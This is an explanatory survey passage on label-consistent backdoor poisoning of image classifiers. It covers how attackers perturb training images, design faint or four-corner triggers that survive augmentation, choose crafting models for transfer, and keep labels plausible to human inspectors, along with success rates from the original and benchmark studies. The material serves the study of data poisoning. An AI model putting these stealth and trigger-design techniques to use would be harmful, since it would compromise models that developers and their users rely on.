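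### From perturbation to poisoned image

After PGD finishes, the attacker adds the trigger to the perturbed image and keeps the original label. If the attacker added the trigger first, PGD could change the trigger's pixels differently in each image, leaving the network no constant pattern to learn.

Adding the trigger last also means that the norm bound ε applies only to the perturbation. In the basic attack, the trigger is a three-by-three square of black or white pixels, which replaces 27 of the image's 3,072 values. The finished image can therefore lie outside the l_p ball, especially for l_∞, where a single large change is enough. Whether a person notices the changes depends on the trigger as well as on ε.

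### Why the perturbation carries over to another model

The perturbation is useful only if it transfers, meaning it also makes the image hard for the victim model, which has different parameters.

In the linear example, a perturbation transfers to the extent that the weights of the crafting model and the victim model point in the same direction. The l_2 perturbation (−0.6, 0.8, 0) came from a crafting model with weights (3, −4, 0). For a victim model with weights (4, −3, 1), it lowers the margin by 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, close to the 5.1 reduction from a perturbation computed for that model. For a victim model with weights (4, 3, 0), the two contributions cancel and the margin doesn't change. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that earlier research links transfer to perturbations that align with a model's weight vectors.

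Stevinson and colleagues propose that two networks with different random starting parameters are sensitive to the same changes because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. One standard classifier for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, computes all 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. The directions that represent the classes cannot all be perpendicular, so strengthening one feature slightly raises or lowers the scores of unrelated classes. A perturbation can combine many of these small side effects to change the prediction.

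Correlations in the data influence which features are close together. Two networks trained on similar data would therefore have similar side effects, and a perturbation that uses them in one would work in the other. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of perturbations that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in perturbations against larger image classifiers. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for networks to be vulnerable.

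*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes changes to the raw input from changes to a network's internal representations. If two networks give the same output for every image but encode the intermediate results differently, any altered image must affect both outputs in the same way. A change made directly to the intermediate results of one network would usually fail in the other, where the same numbers mean something else. The paper reports this pattern in image classifiers too. Altered images can therefore transfer between models with different parameters, as long as the models respond similarly to images. A poisoner changes only the images, and such changes are more likely to transfer than changes to internal representations. However, real networks do not compute exactly the same function, and the argument does not predict how much transfer remains when they differ.

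Transfer is also harder in poisoning than in an attack on a finished model. A finished model processes the perturbed image once, without having trained on it, whereas the victim model trains on it many times with the correct label and may learn to recognise it.

Fowl and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by computing perturbations with five network architectures and training victim models of five architectures on each perturbed dataset. Three architectures appeared in both groups. In all 25 combinations, the victim model's accuracy on clean images was between 6% and 24%, compared with 92% to 95% after training on clean data. Using the same architecture for both models did not always produce the strongest attack. A VGG19 victim model had an accuracy of 21% when the crafting model was also a VGG19, but 11% when it was a ResNet-18. Fowl and colleagues perturbed every image and used no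 trigger, so their results support transfer through training in general. For the backdoor attack, Turner and colleagues found that a crafting model with a different architecture and different training data weakened the attack but did not stop it.

### Why the perturbation stays fixed

The attacker cannot adjust the perturbations while the victim model learns, whereas in adversarial training the developer recomputes them throughout. The objective of adversarial training is

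minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y, θ) over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε ]

In adversarial training, the maximum is inside the brackets and depends on the current θ, so the developer searches for the new worst-case perturbation whenever the parameters change. In poisoning, the maximisation uses the crafting model's θ, which stays fixed.

In the linear example, suppose the victim model starts with the same weights as the crafting model, (3, −4, 0), and trains on the l_2-perturbed bird. The image is now (−0.6, −0.2, 0) and its margin is −1. For a linear model with this loss, each gradient descent step on a bird adds a positive multiple of the image to the weights. Once the steps have added five times the image, the weights are (0, −5, 0) and the margin on the perturbed bird is 1, so the model classifies it correctly. But a new perturbation of the original image, computed for the new weights,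 would give a margin of 0.

A model trained on fixed perturbations only has to fit particular altered images, whereas one trained on recomputed perturbations has to become less sensitive to every small change within the norm ball. Fowl and colleagues use this difference to explain why training on poisoned images does not make a model robust, even though the two procedures look alike.

The example also shows a weakness of the backdoor attack. Even without a trigger, the victim model may eventually learn to classify the perturbed images. The trigger has to reduce the loss before that happens, and Turner and colleagues' loss curves suggest that it did.

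### Which crafting model to use

Turner and colleagues computed their perturbations on adversarially trained models, even though such models resist small changes and so make the attacker's maximisation harder. They chose these models because large perturbations against them tend to make an image look like another class, whereas those against standard models often look like noise to a person. They hypothesised that strong evidence for a wrong class forces the victim model to put a large weight on the trigger.

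They compared the two kinds of crafting model in their earlier manuscript. The attacks performed about equally well with an l_2 bound of 300, which they used in their main experiments. With a bound of 600, they observed a large difference and attributed it to the resemblance to other classes, which implies that the adversarially trained model did better. They published success rates for this comparison only at 300, so the size of the advantage at 600 is unknown.

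Awad and colleagues found a similar advantage in attacks on finished models. They computed perturbations on standard and adversarially trained versions of four ImageNet classifiers, then applied them to both versions of eight larger classifiers. The l_∞ bound was 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. They used a variant of PGD that averages gradients over darker copies of the image and carries some of each step's direction into the next. The table gives the attacked models' average accuracy on 2,000 perturbed images, so a lower figure means better transfer.

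| Crafting model | Attacked model: standard | Attacked model: adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Figures are directly comparable only within a column, because the two kinds of attacked model also differ in accuracy on clean images. Most victim models are standard models, and against these the adversarially trained crafting model had an advantage of about six percentage points. Its advantage was 35 points against adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which gives them a shared weakness.

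In availability poisoning, however, Fowl and colleagues found the opposite. When they crafted perturbations with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, victim models still reached 78% to 86% accuracy on clean images, compared with 6% to 11% when they used a standard ResNet-18. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that adversarially trained models classify images by features that small perturbations do not easily disturb.

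The results may differ because the two attacks need different things from the perturbation. In availability poisoning, the victim model has to learn the perturbations as signs of a class, and standard crafting models produce patterns that other networks learn readily. In the backdoor attack, the victim model has to learn the trigger, and the perturbation only has to make the image harder to classify under its label. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments that also differed in their norms, bounds and datasets, and none of them varied only the purpose of the attack.

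For the backdoor attack, the choice of crafting model mattered little at the bound Turner and colleagues chose. The difference they saw was at a bound of 600, where a few of the images already looked mislabelled to them.

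## How far can an image be changed before its label stops looking right?

A larger norm bound lets the attacker make an image harder for a network to classify, but eventually a person who looks at the image will doubt its label. That person might check whether the label fits the image, whether someone has altered the image, or whether it is unusual for the dataset. An image can pass one of these checks and fail another, so how far it can be changed depends on which checks the person makes.

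Turner and colleagues call their images "label-consistent", meaning only that each label fits its image. In their earlier manuscript, they accept that a filter may flag the images as outliers, because an attacker cannot prepare for every method of inspection. They expect a person who looks at a flagged image to see a poor picture of a bird labelled "bird" and not be suspicious, since standard datasets contain many poor pictures.

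In one test, researchers perturbed 300 aeroplane images and ranked the training set with the same simple filter that had exposed mislabelled poison. One perturbed aeroplane was among the 20 images with the lowest label probabilities, but its label still looked correct to the researchers.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, point out that a change too small to see can still move an image into a part of a network's feature space where clean images are rare. Unaltered images can be outliers too. A visible flaw doesn't always make a label look wrong, since people would still label a grainy photograph of a bird as a bird.

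### The bounds that Turner and colleagues tested

Turner and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images within l_2 bounds of 300, 600 and 1,200 and l_∞ bounds of 8, 16 and 32, for pixel values from 0 to 255. Their manuscript shows two randomly chosen images from each class at all six settings, next to the originals.

At the lowest bound for each norm, the researchers saw no substantial difference between the images and the originals, even side by side. At the middle bounds, a few images seemed to have changed class. At the highest bounds, the distortion was obvious and many images seemed to have changed class. The later paper reports that, at the l_2 bound of 300 used in their main experiments, every image they inspected fitted its label.

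This is weak evidence about what other people would see. The researchers inspected the images themselves, knowing what the originals showed, and they don't report how many they looked at. The 20 images in the manuscript are too few to rule out a modest failure rate. If 14% of perturbed images looked mislabelled, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who poisoned 300 images would have about 42 that looked mislabelled.

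They also inspected the 20 poisoned images from each attack with the lowest label probabilities, and report that none made by their own methods were clearly mislabelled. This is a stricter check than inspecting a random sample, assuming that images with low label probabilities are also more likely to look wrong to a person. Neither of their papers includes a test with independent viewers.

### What the bounds mean in pixel values

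An l_2 bound is easier to picture as an average change per pixel value. For an image with n values, dividing the l_2 distance by √n gives the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l_2 bound of 300 allows a root-mean-square change of 300/√3,072 ≈ 5.4 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 2% of the full range.

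The same bound is much tighter for a larger image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, and a bound of 300 allows an average change of only 0.8 levels. Because the larger image has 49 times as many values, it would need a bound seven times as large, or 2,100, to allow the same average change as the smaller one.

The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. Within an l_2 bound of 300, the attacker could change one value by the full 255 levels, or change every value in only a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image by 10.8 levels. An l_∞ bound of 8 rules out both changes, but it lets all 3,072 values change by 8 levels at once, which gives an l_2 distance of 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443.

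| Bound on CIFAR-10 | Largest l_2 distance | Largest root-mean-square change, in levels | Verdict of Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2, 300 | 300 | 5.4 | Labels plausible |
| l_∞, 8 | 443 | 8 | Labels plausible |
| l_2, 600 | 600 | 10.8 | A few images seem mislabelled |
| l_∞, 16 | 887 | 16 | A few images seem mislabelled |
| l_2, 1,200 | 1,200 | 21.7 | Obvious distortion, often another class |
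| l_∞, 32 | 1,774 | 32 | Obvious distortion, often another class |

In these tests, judgements of whether a label still looks right follow the size of the average change, but they do not carry over to other images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used an l_∞ bound of 32 on ImageNet photographs. They considered the perturbations noticeable but too small to change the class for a viewer with unlimited time. Turner and colleagues found that the same bound often changed the apparent class of a CIFAR-10 image. A larger photograph contains more detail that can survive a perturbation, which may explain part of the difference. The models used to craft the perturbations also differed, since Turner and colleagues used adversarially trained ones.

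A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without the norm, the resolution and the pixel scale.

### Strong perturbations can look like another class

Larger perturbations generally made the backdoor attack more successful, so the attacker has a reason to make them as large as possible. The drawback depends on the model used to craft them. A standard model produces noise-like perturbations that make the image look damaged but leave the bird recognisable. Perturbations from an adversarially trained model add visible features of another class, which makes the label doubtful.

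If the hypothesis of Turner and colleagues is right, this creates a conflict for the attacker, because he also needs that evidence for a wrong class to make the network rely on the trigger. The label stays plausible only while networks respond to the evidence much more strongly than people do, and as ε grows, people start to see it too.

Perturbations that transfer well may be especially likely to make an image's label look wrong. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cat so that networks would classify it as a dog, computing the perturbation on between one and ten networks. In their judgment, the image looked more like a dog as they used more networks. They chose this cat because it already resembled a dog, and they show the effect on only this one image. Still, it suggests that an attacker who optimises against many networks to reach an unknown victim model could make the label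 less plausible.

### How visible is the trigger?

The standard trigger, a three-by-three square of black and white pixels, is easy to see and looks unnatural. The label is still correct, because a bird with a square in the corner is still a bird, but the square shows that someone has edited the image. An inspector who finds the same square in several bird images will probably investigate.

Turner and colleagues therefore designed a fainter version that adjusts the nine pixels instead of replacing them. The attacker adds a fixed amount, the amplitude, to every colour value where the pattern is white and subtracts it where the pattern is black, then clips the results to the valid range. With an amplitude of 16, a pixel value of 120 becomes 136 or 104. With an amplitude of 255, it becomes 255 or 0, which reproduces the original black-and-white trigger.

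They tried amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255. The square covers 27 colour values, so these amplitudes change the image by an l_2 distance of at most 83, 166, 333 and 1,325. At an amplitude of 64, the small square can therefore change the image by a larger l_2 distance than a perturbation of the whole image with a bound of 300. An inspector can't tell from the l_2 distance alone which change would be easier to notice, since one is concentrated in a corner and the other is spread over the picture.

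Fainter triggers were much less noticeable but made the attack less effective when the attacker poisoned few images. In the manuscript, Turner and colleagues chose an amplitude of 32 as a compromise. They show five random images from each class with that trigger and an l_2 perturbation of 300, and judge that the poisoned images do not differ significantly from the originals. They used an amplitude of 16 for the overall attack in the later paper.

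They also put a copy of the trigger in each corner so that at least one would remain when the victim's training procedure randomly flipped and cropped the images. This gives an inspector four marks to notice instead of one.

The trigger needs to be faint only in the training images. Once the victim model is in use, the attacker may be able to show it the full black-and-white pattern if nobody is checking its inputs. Turner and colleagues found that a model trained on the faint trigger responded more strongly to the full pattern.

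### Would other people accept the labels?

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) provides the closest independent evidence. The researchers asked people recruited online to classify 25 small images each, choosing from ten labels. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 test images and computed perturbations against an adversarially trained network published by Mądry and colleagues. Turner and colleagues used the same kind of network as a crafting model.

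Separate groups of participants saw unaltered images, perturbed images that the researchers had tried to keep similar to the originals, and perturbed images that they had tried to make dissimilar at the same l_p distance. The researchers controlled similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the share of answers that matched the correct label, with distances converted to a 0 to 255 scale.

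| Images shown | l_2 distance of 1,530 | l_∞ distance of 25.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 91% |
| Perturbed, high similarity | 89% | 79% |
| Perturbed, low similarity | 57% | 36% |

People got 7% to 9% of the unaltered images wrong, probably because CIFAR-10 images are so small. We should therefore expect some labels to look wrong to some viewers even in a perfectly label-consistent attack.

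At an l_2 distance of 1,530, about five times the bound of 300 that Turner and colleagues chose, people were almost as accurate on the high-similarity images as on the unaltered ones. The difference was not statistically significant, though only 63 people saw these two sets of images. This suggests that their bound is fairly safe, but only indirectly, because Turner and colleagues did not design their perturbations to keep similarity high. In their own test at 1,200, many images seemed to have changed class. At an l_∞ distance of 25.5, between their middle and highest bounds, accuracy fell significantly even on high-similarity images, which fits their judgements more closely.

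Choosing one label from ten is also harder than a data inspector's job. Inspectors see the label and only have to decide whether it could be right, so they may accept images that people in this study would have classified differently.

### Blind tests of later poisoned images

Later studies have shown people images without telling them which were poisoned. Most of these tests measure whether people can find the altered image, not whether its label looks right to them.

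*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 participants, after being told about typical backdoor triggers, tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They saw 200 groups for each of three datasets and did no better than chance. The paper reports the share of wrong choices, which would be 80% from guessing alone, so a high score is less impressive than it sounds.

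In *Megatron* (2024), a paper on attacking vision transformers, volunteers rated the similarity of clean and poisoned images, shown side by side, from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. The poisoned image was always on the right, which is acceptable for rating similarity but not for testing detection. A separate detection test shuffled the positions.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) comes closer to testing labels, though for a different kind of data. Developers often train text-to-image systems on people's judgements of which of two images is better. The paper's attack uses feature collision to alter images within an l_∞ bound of 8, and relies on honest annotators to choose the altered image. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs and preferred the altered image in 92% of them, which gave the attacker the intended label. In a separate task, they flagged only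 one pair in 120 as suspicious. The paper describes this evidence as direct but limited, because the study was small.

People can sometimes see changes made under an l_∞ bound of 8. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested whether people could detect perturbations with l_∞ bounds from 1 to 8. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones fairly consistently. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, and participants were looking for perturbations, whereas an annotator comparing two images for quality has no particular reason to do so.

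Tests of this kind also need unaltered images for comparison. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), a study of altered faces, participants rated how conspicuous the perturbations were in 100 images, 25 of which had none. For those 25 images, 7.4% of the ratings were still in the "conspicuous" range. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken a similar figure for the altered images as evidence that people had detected the attack.

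### Can a small perturbation change what people see?

A perturbation might influence people even if they don't notice it. If the changes that fool networks also push human perception towards the wrong class, a label could become less convincing before the image looks damaged.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. Each participant saw a photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed class-targeted perturbations with an l_∞ size of 32, using ten networks that each had an extra layer to imitate the blurring of the human eye.

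Any visible change might cause mistakes by making a picture less clear. For comparison, the researchers also added the same perturbations upside down, which kept their size and texture but broke their alignment with the picture. On average, people made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones.

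In another condition, neither of the two answers was correct. For example, the researchers perturbed an image of an aeroplane to look more like a dog to the networks, then asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. More than half the time, people chose the class that the perturbation favoured. This is better evidence that the perturbation influenced people towards a particular class, because a loss of image quality would not favour either answer.

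These results have little direct bearing on data inspection, since inspectors usually look at an image for longer than a fraction of a second. Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations generally did not change which class people saw when they had no time limit.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) qualifies that finding by reporting a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit. People chose the wrong animal 13.5% of the time with aligned perturbations and 8.9% of the time with flipped ones. The researchers acknowledge that such large perturbations may simply have covered important parts of some images.

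They then tested smaller perturbations, with l_∞ bounds ε from 2 to 16, on nearly 1,200 people in three experiments. Each person viewed two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, someone might choose which of two almost identical pictures of an elephant looked more like a clock. People chose the version that networks favoured more often than chance, by about 4 to 6 percentage points, and this bias grew with ε.

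In these three experiments, both pictures showed the same obvious class, which removed its influence and let a weak effect appear. Participants did not have to mistake an elephant for a clock. An inspector who only needs to confirm that a picture shows an elephant can rely on everything in it besides the perturbation. The results are good evidence that people are slightly sensitive to these perturbations, but they give no reason to expect that people would reject the labels.

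Researchers also disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict a network's label for many kinds of image, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak, varied between people and images, and fell nearly to chance once researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the original experiments used images that were either synthetic or conspicuously altered, so the dispute matters less for photographs with small perturbations.

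### Why a norm cannot replace a person's judgement

Sharif and colleagues argue that a norm bound is not a substitute for human judgement, because some images within the bound don't look like the original and some outside it do.

Examples of the second failure come from earlier work on small shifts and rotations. Two CIFAR-sized images still looked much the same after such a change, even though at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed. The l_2 distance was at least 4,037 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than 13 times the bound of 300.

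Their own experiments show the first failure. People misclassified far more of the low-similarity images than of the high-similarity ones at the same distance. The gap was even wider for handwritten digits, where the researchers measured distance by the number of pixels changed (l_0). An automatic attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, and people still read 97% of the digits correctly. When a team member edited digits by hand to mislead both people and the network, he changed 4.5% of the pixels, and people read only 3% of the digits correctly.

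Sharif and colleagues do not conclude from this that earlier adversarial images looked wrong to people, since an attack may produce harmless-looking changes even when its bound permits worse ones. They also tested larger bounds than Turner and colleagues chose, and they acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible within tighter limits. In such cases, however, the label stays plausible because the bound is small, and researchers have to check how small it must be for each kind of image.

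Whether a changed image still fits its label also depends on which norm is used to limit the change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits from different classes with noisy copies of the same digit. Some digits of another class were closer in l_2 distance than the noisy copies. With pixel values from 0 to 1, for example, a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart. Their l_∞ distance was 0.996, almost the largest possible, so a tight l_∞ bound would prevent an attacker from turning one into the other. But Goodfellow adds that other examples favour other norms.

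### Perceptual measures

Some researchers report measures intended to match human perception more closely. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is common, but for images of a fixed size it only restates the l_2 distance:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change)

A perturbation with an l_2 distance of 300 on a CIFAR-10 image has a PSNR of 33.5 decibels. *The Alignment Illusion* reports values above 35 decibels for its poisoned images, which corresponds to an average change of less than 4.5 levels. PSNR makes images of different sizes easier to compare, but like l_2, it doesn't account for where the changes are or what they look like.

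SSIM takes local structure into account, and the difference between the high- and low-similarity images suggests that it captures something people use. But it can also be misleading. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 for a slightly transformed image that still looked like the original. In another example, pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. The SSIM of about 0.90 that *The Alignment Illusion* reports for its poisoned images is therefore not enough to establish that their labels still fit.

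*The Alignment Illusion* also reports LPIPS, which measures how far apart two images are in the internal features of a trained network. The paper describes its values of 0.22 to 0.23 as relatively small perceptual shifts. LPIPS may be less reliable for adversarial images than for ordinary distortions, and could overestimate the change a person would see, because the attacker computes the perturbation to change how a network represents the image.

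Combining several measures does not necessarily solve the problem. If a slightly rotated image fails two measures, for example, requiring images to pass both will still exclude it. Sharif and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also test their images on people. They also suggest setting a separate bound for each image, because the same change may be harmless in one picture and obvious in another. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that a small change in pixel values can look larger in a dark part of an image, which is one reason for this difference.

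## How well does the attack work, and under what conditions?

In the original experiments, the label-consistent attack needed 75 to 300 poisoned images to plant a working backdoor in a small classifier. Later tests under other conditions mostly found much lower success rates, and a comparison from 2026 found almost no effect. These tests differ in the number of poisoned images, the strength of the trigger and how the victim trains the model, and any of these can determine whether the attack succeeds.

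### The original experiments on CIFAR-10

Turner and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet), a common type of image classifier, from scratch with a standard procedure that they did not adjust for the attack. They used each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as the target class and poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of its training images. In the basic experiments, the trigger was a fully visible black-and-white square in one corner, and they trained the network without randomly flipping or cropping the images.

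With perturbations within an l_2 bound of 300, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the classes using 75 poisoned images. With the trigger alone, the success rate passed 50% for only one class, even with 1,250 poisoned images. For at least four classes, therefore, perturbing the images helped the attacker more than poisoning about 17 times as many without perturbations.

Turner and colleagues report in their earlier manuscript that perturbation substantially raised the success rate for almost every class at every number of poisoned images they tested except 20, which achieved little. They published most of the per-class rates as curves, and a threshold such as "above 50% on half of the classes" hides how widely the classes differed.

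Larger perturbations made the attack stronger. Turner and colleagues tested three bounds for each norm on aeroplanes, a randomly chosen class. With 75 poisoned images, the middle and highest bounds (600 and 1,200 for l_2, 16 and 32 for l_∞) all gave success rates above 70%, while the trigger on unaltered aeroplanes had a success rate near zero. Turner and colleagues used an l_2 bound of 300 in the main experiments, accepting a lower success rate to keep the labels plausible.

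### Percentages of a class and of a dataset

Turner and colleagues report poisoned images as a share of the target class, but other papers report them as a share of the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, the two percentages differ by a factor of ten.

| Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
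| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

The gap between the poisoned share of the training set and the poisoned share of the target class widens with more classes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 520 images in a dataset of 129,395 with 100 classes in *Checkerboard*, a preprint that compares ten clean-label backdoor attacks. That is 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, 0.4% is a share of the target class and means only 20 images, so comparing the two percentages directly would wrongly suggest that the attackers had made the same effort.

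Comparing attacks at the same poisoning percentage may still be misleading. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested four poisoning attacks, including the label-consistent one, on training sets of different sizes. Success rates changed with the size of the dataset even though 1% of the images were always poisoned, and there was no consistent trend. A description of an attack should therefore include the number of poisoned images, the size of the class and the size of the dataset.

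### Accuracy on clean images

The attack did not appear to affect clean accuracy as long as some images of the target class remained unaltered. Turner and colleagues' network classified 92% of clean test images correctly when trained with random flips and crops, and 87% without them.

The exception was poisoning all 5,000 images of the target class, which left the network unable to recognise that class without the trigger. The class makes up a tenth of the test set, so overall accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points. If the network had been equally accurate on every class, its overall accuracy would have fallen from 87% to about 78%.

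A developer would notice a loss of that size, especially if they check accuracy for each class. An attacker has little reason to poison that much of the class, because the attack already works with a small part of it.

### Fainter triggers need more images

The success rates above are for a clearly visible trigger. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on dogs with the fainter trigger, at amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64.

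With 20 or 75 poisoned images, the success rate was near zero at all three amplitudes. With 300, the attack worked at all three, and each doubling of the amplitude between 16 and 64 raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 64 to the full black-and-white square made little further difference. At an amplitude of 32, the attack succeeded on all ten classes with 300 or more images.

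An attacker who uses a less visible trigger therefore needs more poisoned images, perhaps four times as many. This factor is rough because Turner and colleagues didn't test any number of poisoned images between 75 and 300.

Applying the full trigger when the model is in use restores much of the attack success lost by training on a faint one. Turner and colleagues trained models on a trigger with an amplitude of 16. Whenever this faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full trigger succeeded essentially 100% of the time.

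The two-feature model helps explain why the jump is so large. Suppose the faint trigger adds 3 to the margin for "bird" and a truck has a content margin of −4. The total is −1, which gives "bird" a probability of 27%. If the full pattern doubles the trigger's contribution to 6, the total is 2 and the probability is 88%. A small success rate with a faint trigger therefore does not show that the backdoor is harmless, because many images may be just short of the boundary.

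If a person inspects the inputs to the finished model, however, the success rate of the faint trigger is the more relevant measure.

### Data augmentation can defeat the trigger or strengthen it

Developers usually train image classifiers with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images each time the model processes them. The standard procedure for CIFAR-10 flips images from left to right and crops them slightly. The attacker has to add the trigger before augmentation, which can then move the trigger or cut part of it off.

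Suppose each crop shifts the picture by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, with 25 equally likely shifts. A three-by-three square in the bottom right corner loses pixels whenever the picture moves right or down, so it stays whole in only nine of the 25 cases. Half the time, a flip also moves the square to the left side and mirrors its pattern. The network then rarely trains on the exact trigger that the attacker will use later.

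Turner and colleagues found that augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially ineffective in an experiment with frogs as the target class. The four-corner trigger restored the attack. Its copies are mirror images of one another, so flipping the picture leaves the pattern unchanged. If the picture shifts down and to the right, for example, the copy in the top left corner stays whole.

With a copy of the trigger in each of the four corners, the attack was more successful with augmentation than without it. The extra copies alone do not explain this gain, because the one-corner and four-corner triggers performed about equally well without augmentation. Turner and colleagues conjecture that augmentation encourages the network to rely on the trigger by making the overall learning problem harder, since the network must also classify altered versions of each image.

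Augmentation may also make it harder for the network to memorise individual perturbed images, which would leave it one less way to reduce its loss without the trigger. Both explanations fit the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

In their most realistic test, Turner and colleagues combined augmentation with four faint triggers of amplitude 16 and perturbations within the l_2 bound of 300, and ran the attack on all ten classes. It succeeded when they poisoned at least 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. That is a better guide to the number an attacker would need in practice than 75, which applies to a visible trigger and an unusual training procedure.

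### When the attacker does not know the victim model

To test an attacker with less knowledge, Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained VGG, an older network design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. They chose it because adversarial perturbations tend to transfer less well between VGGs and ResNets than between other types of network.

Turner and colleagues also trained the crafting model on different images, 50,000 taken at random from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10. The attack was weaker than with a matching crafting model, but its success rates were still substantially higher than those of the trigger on unaltered images.

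This is encouraging for the attacker, but the attacker still knew the victim model's classes and image size. Turner and colleagues also changed the architecture and the data together, so we cannot tell from their result which mismatch weakened the attack.

An attacker with no generative model can use a much cruder method, blending the pixels of each target-class image with those of a randomly chosen CINIC-10 image. This was generally weaker than interpolation with a GAN, but it also did better than the trigger alone. An attacker can therefore gain something by making images harder to classify in almost any way that leaves evidence for another class, even if he knows little about the victim.

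### A stricter benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether published poisoning attacks work outside the conditions in which their developers had tested them. They first recreated one of the original settings for each attack. For the label-consistent attack, they poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations within an l_∞ bound of 16/255, added a three-by-three patch to one corner and trained a narrow ResNet from scratch without augmentation. The attack succeeded in 86% of trials.

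This percentage is the share of trials in which the model misclassified one particular test image bearing the trigger, so it differs slightly from an attack success rate. For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the classes and images at random and trained a model. Turner and colleagues trained a model and checked thousands of test images. Averaged over many random trials, the two measures should be similar, but a trial with a single test image provides much less information. With 100 trials, the standard error for a rate of 86% is about 3.5 percentage points.

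They then designed a common benchmark for six attacks. It also allowed 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, but the victims trained with augmentation, and the l_∞ bound was 8/255. The attacker had a ResNet-18, and the victim models were a ResNet-18 and two other architectures. The label-consistent attack succeeded in 1% of trials, a rate low enough that ordinary classification mistakes could account for it.

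The benchmark changed several conditions at once, so no single change explains the fall from 86% to 1%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues changed conditions one at a time, augmentation and the tighter bound each weakened every attack they tested. Many of the attacks also did much worse against a ResNet-18, a more common choice than the networks in the original experiments.

Two of the benchmark's rules probably make the label-consistent attack look weaker than it is. First, the benchmark applies its bound of 8/255 to the whole poisoned image, including the trigger. The original attack bounds only the perturbation, and even the faintest trigger that Turner and colleagues tested had an amplitude of 16/255. Second, the benchmark allows a backdoor attack only one five-by-five patch. This appears to rule out placing copies of the trigger in all four corners, which made the original attack work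 with data augmentation.

The benchmark is therefore a poor test of the best version of the attack, but it is better evidence that the attack is fragile, since modest and reasonable changes to the conditions made it fail. Other attacks were fragile too. In the same test on CIFAR-10, the most successful of the six reached 26%, and the other five stayed below 3%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested victims who take a network trained on clean data and train only its last layer, keeping the other layers fixed. With 25 poisoned images among 2,500, the label-consistent attack succeeded in 5% of trials when the attacker knew the network and 6.5% when the attacker did not. This is probably because the fixed layers cannot learn to detect a new trigger. In *BadNets*, by contrast, some filters in the network's first layer responded to the trigger.

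On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the attack never succeeded against networks trained from scratch. But Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 such trials, and an attack with a 10% success rate would still fail all 25 about 7% of the time.

### Choosing the images instead of perturbing them

The number of images an attacker needs also depends on which ones he poisons. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with naturally hard images, the attacker supplies the images for one class and knows nothing about the victim model or the other training data. He has much less information than the attacker in Turner and colleagues' main experiments.

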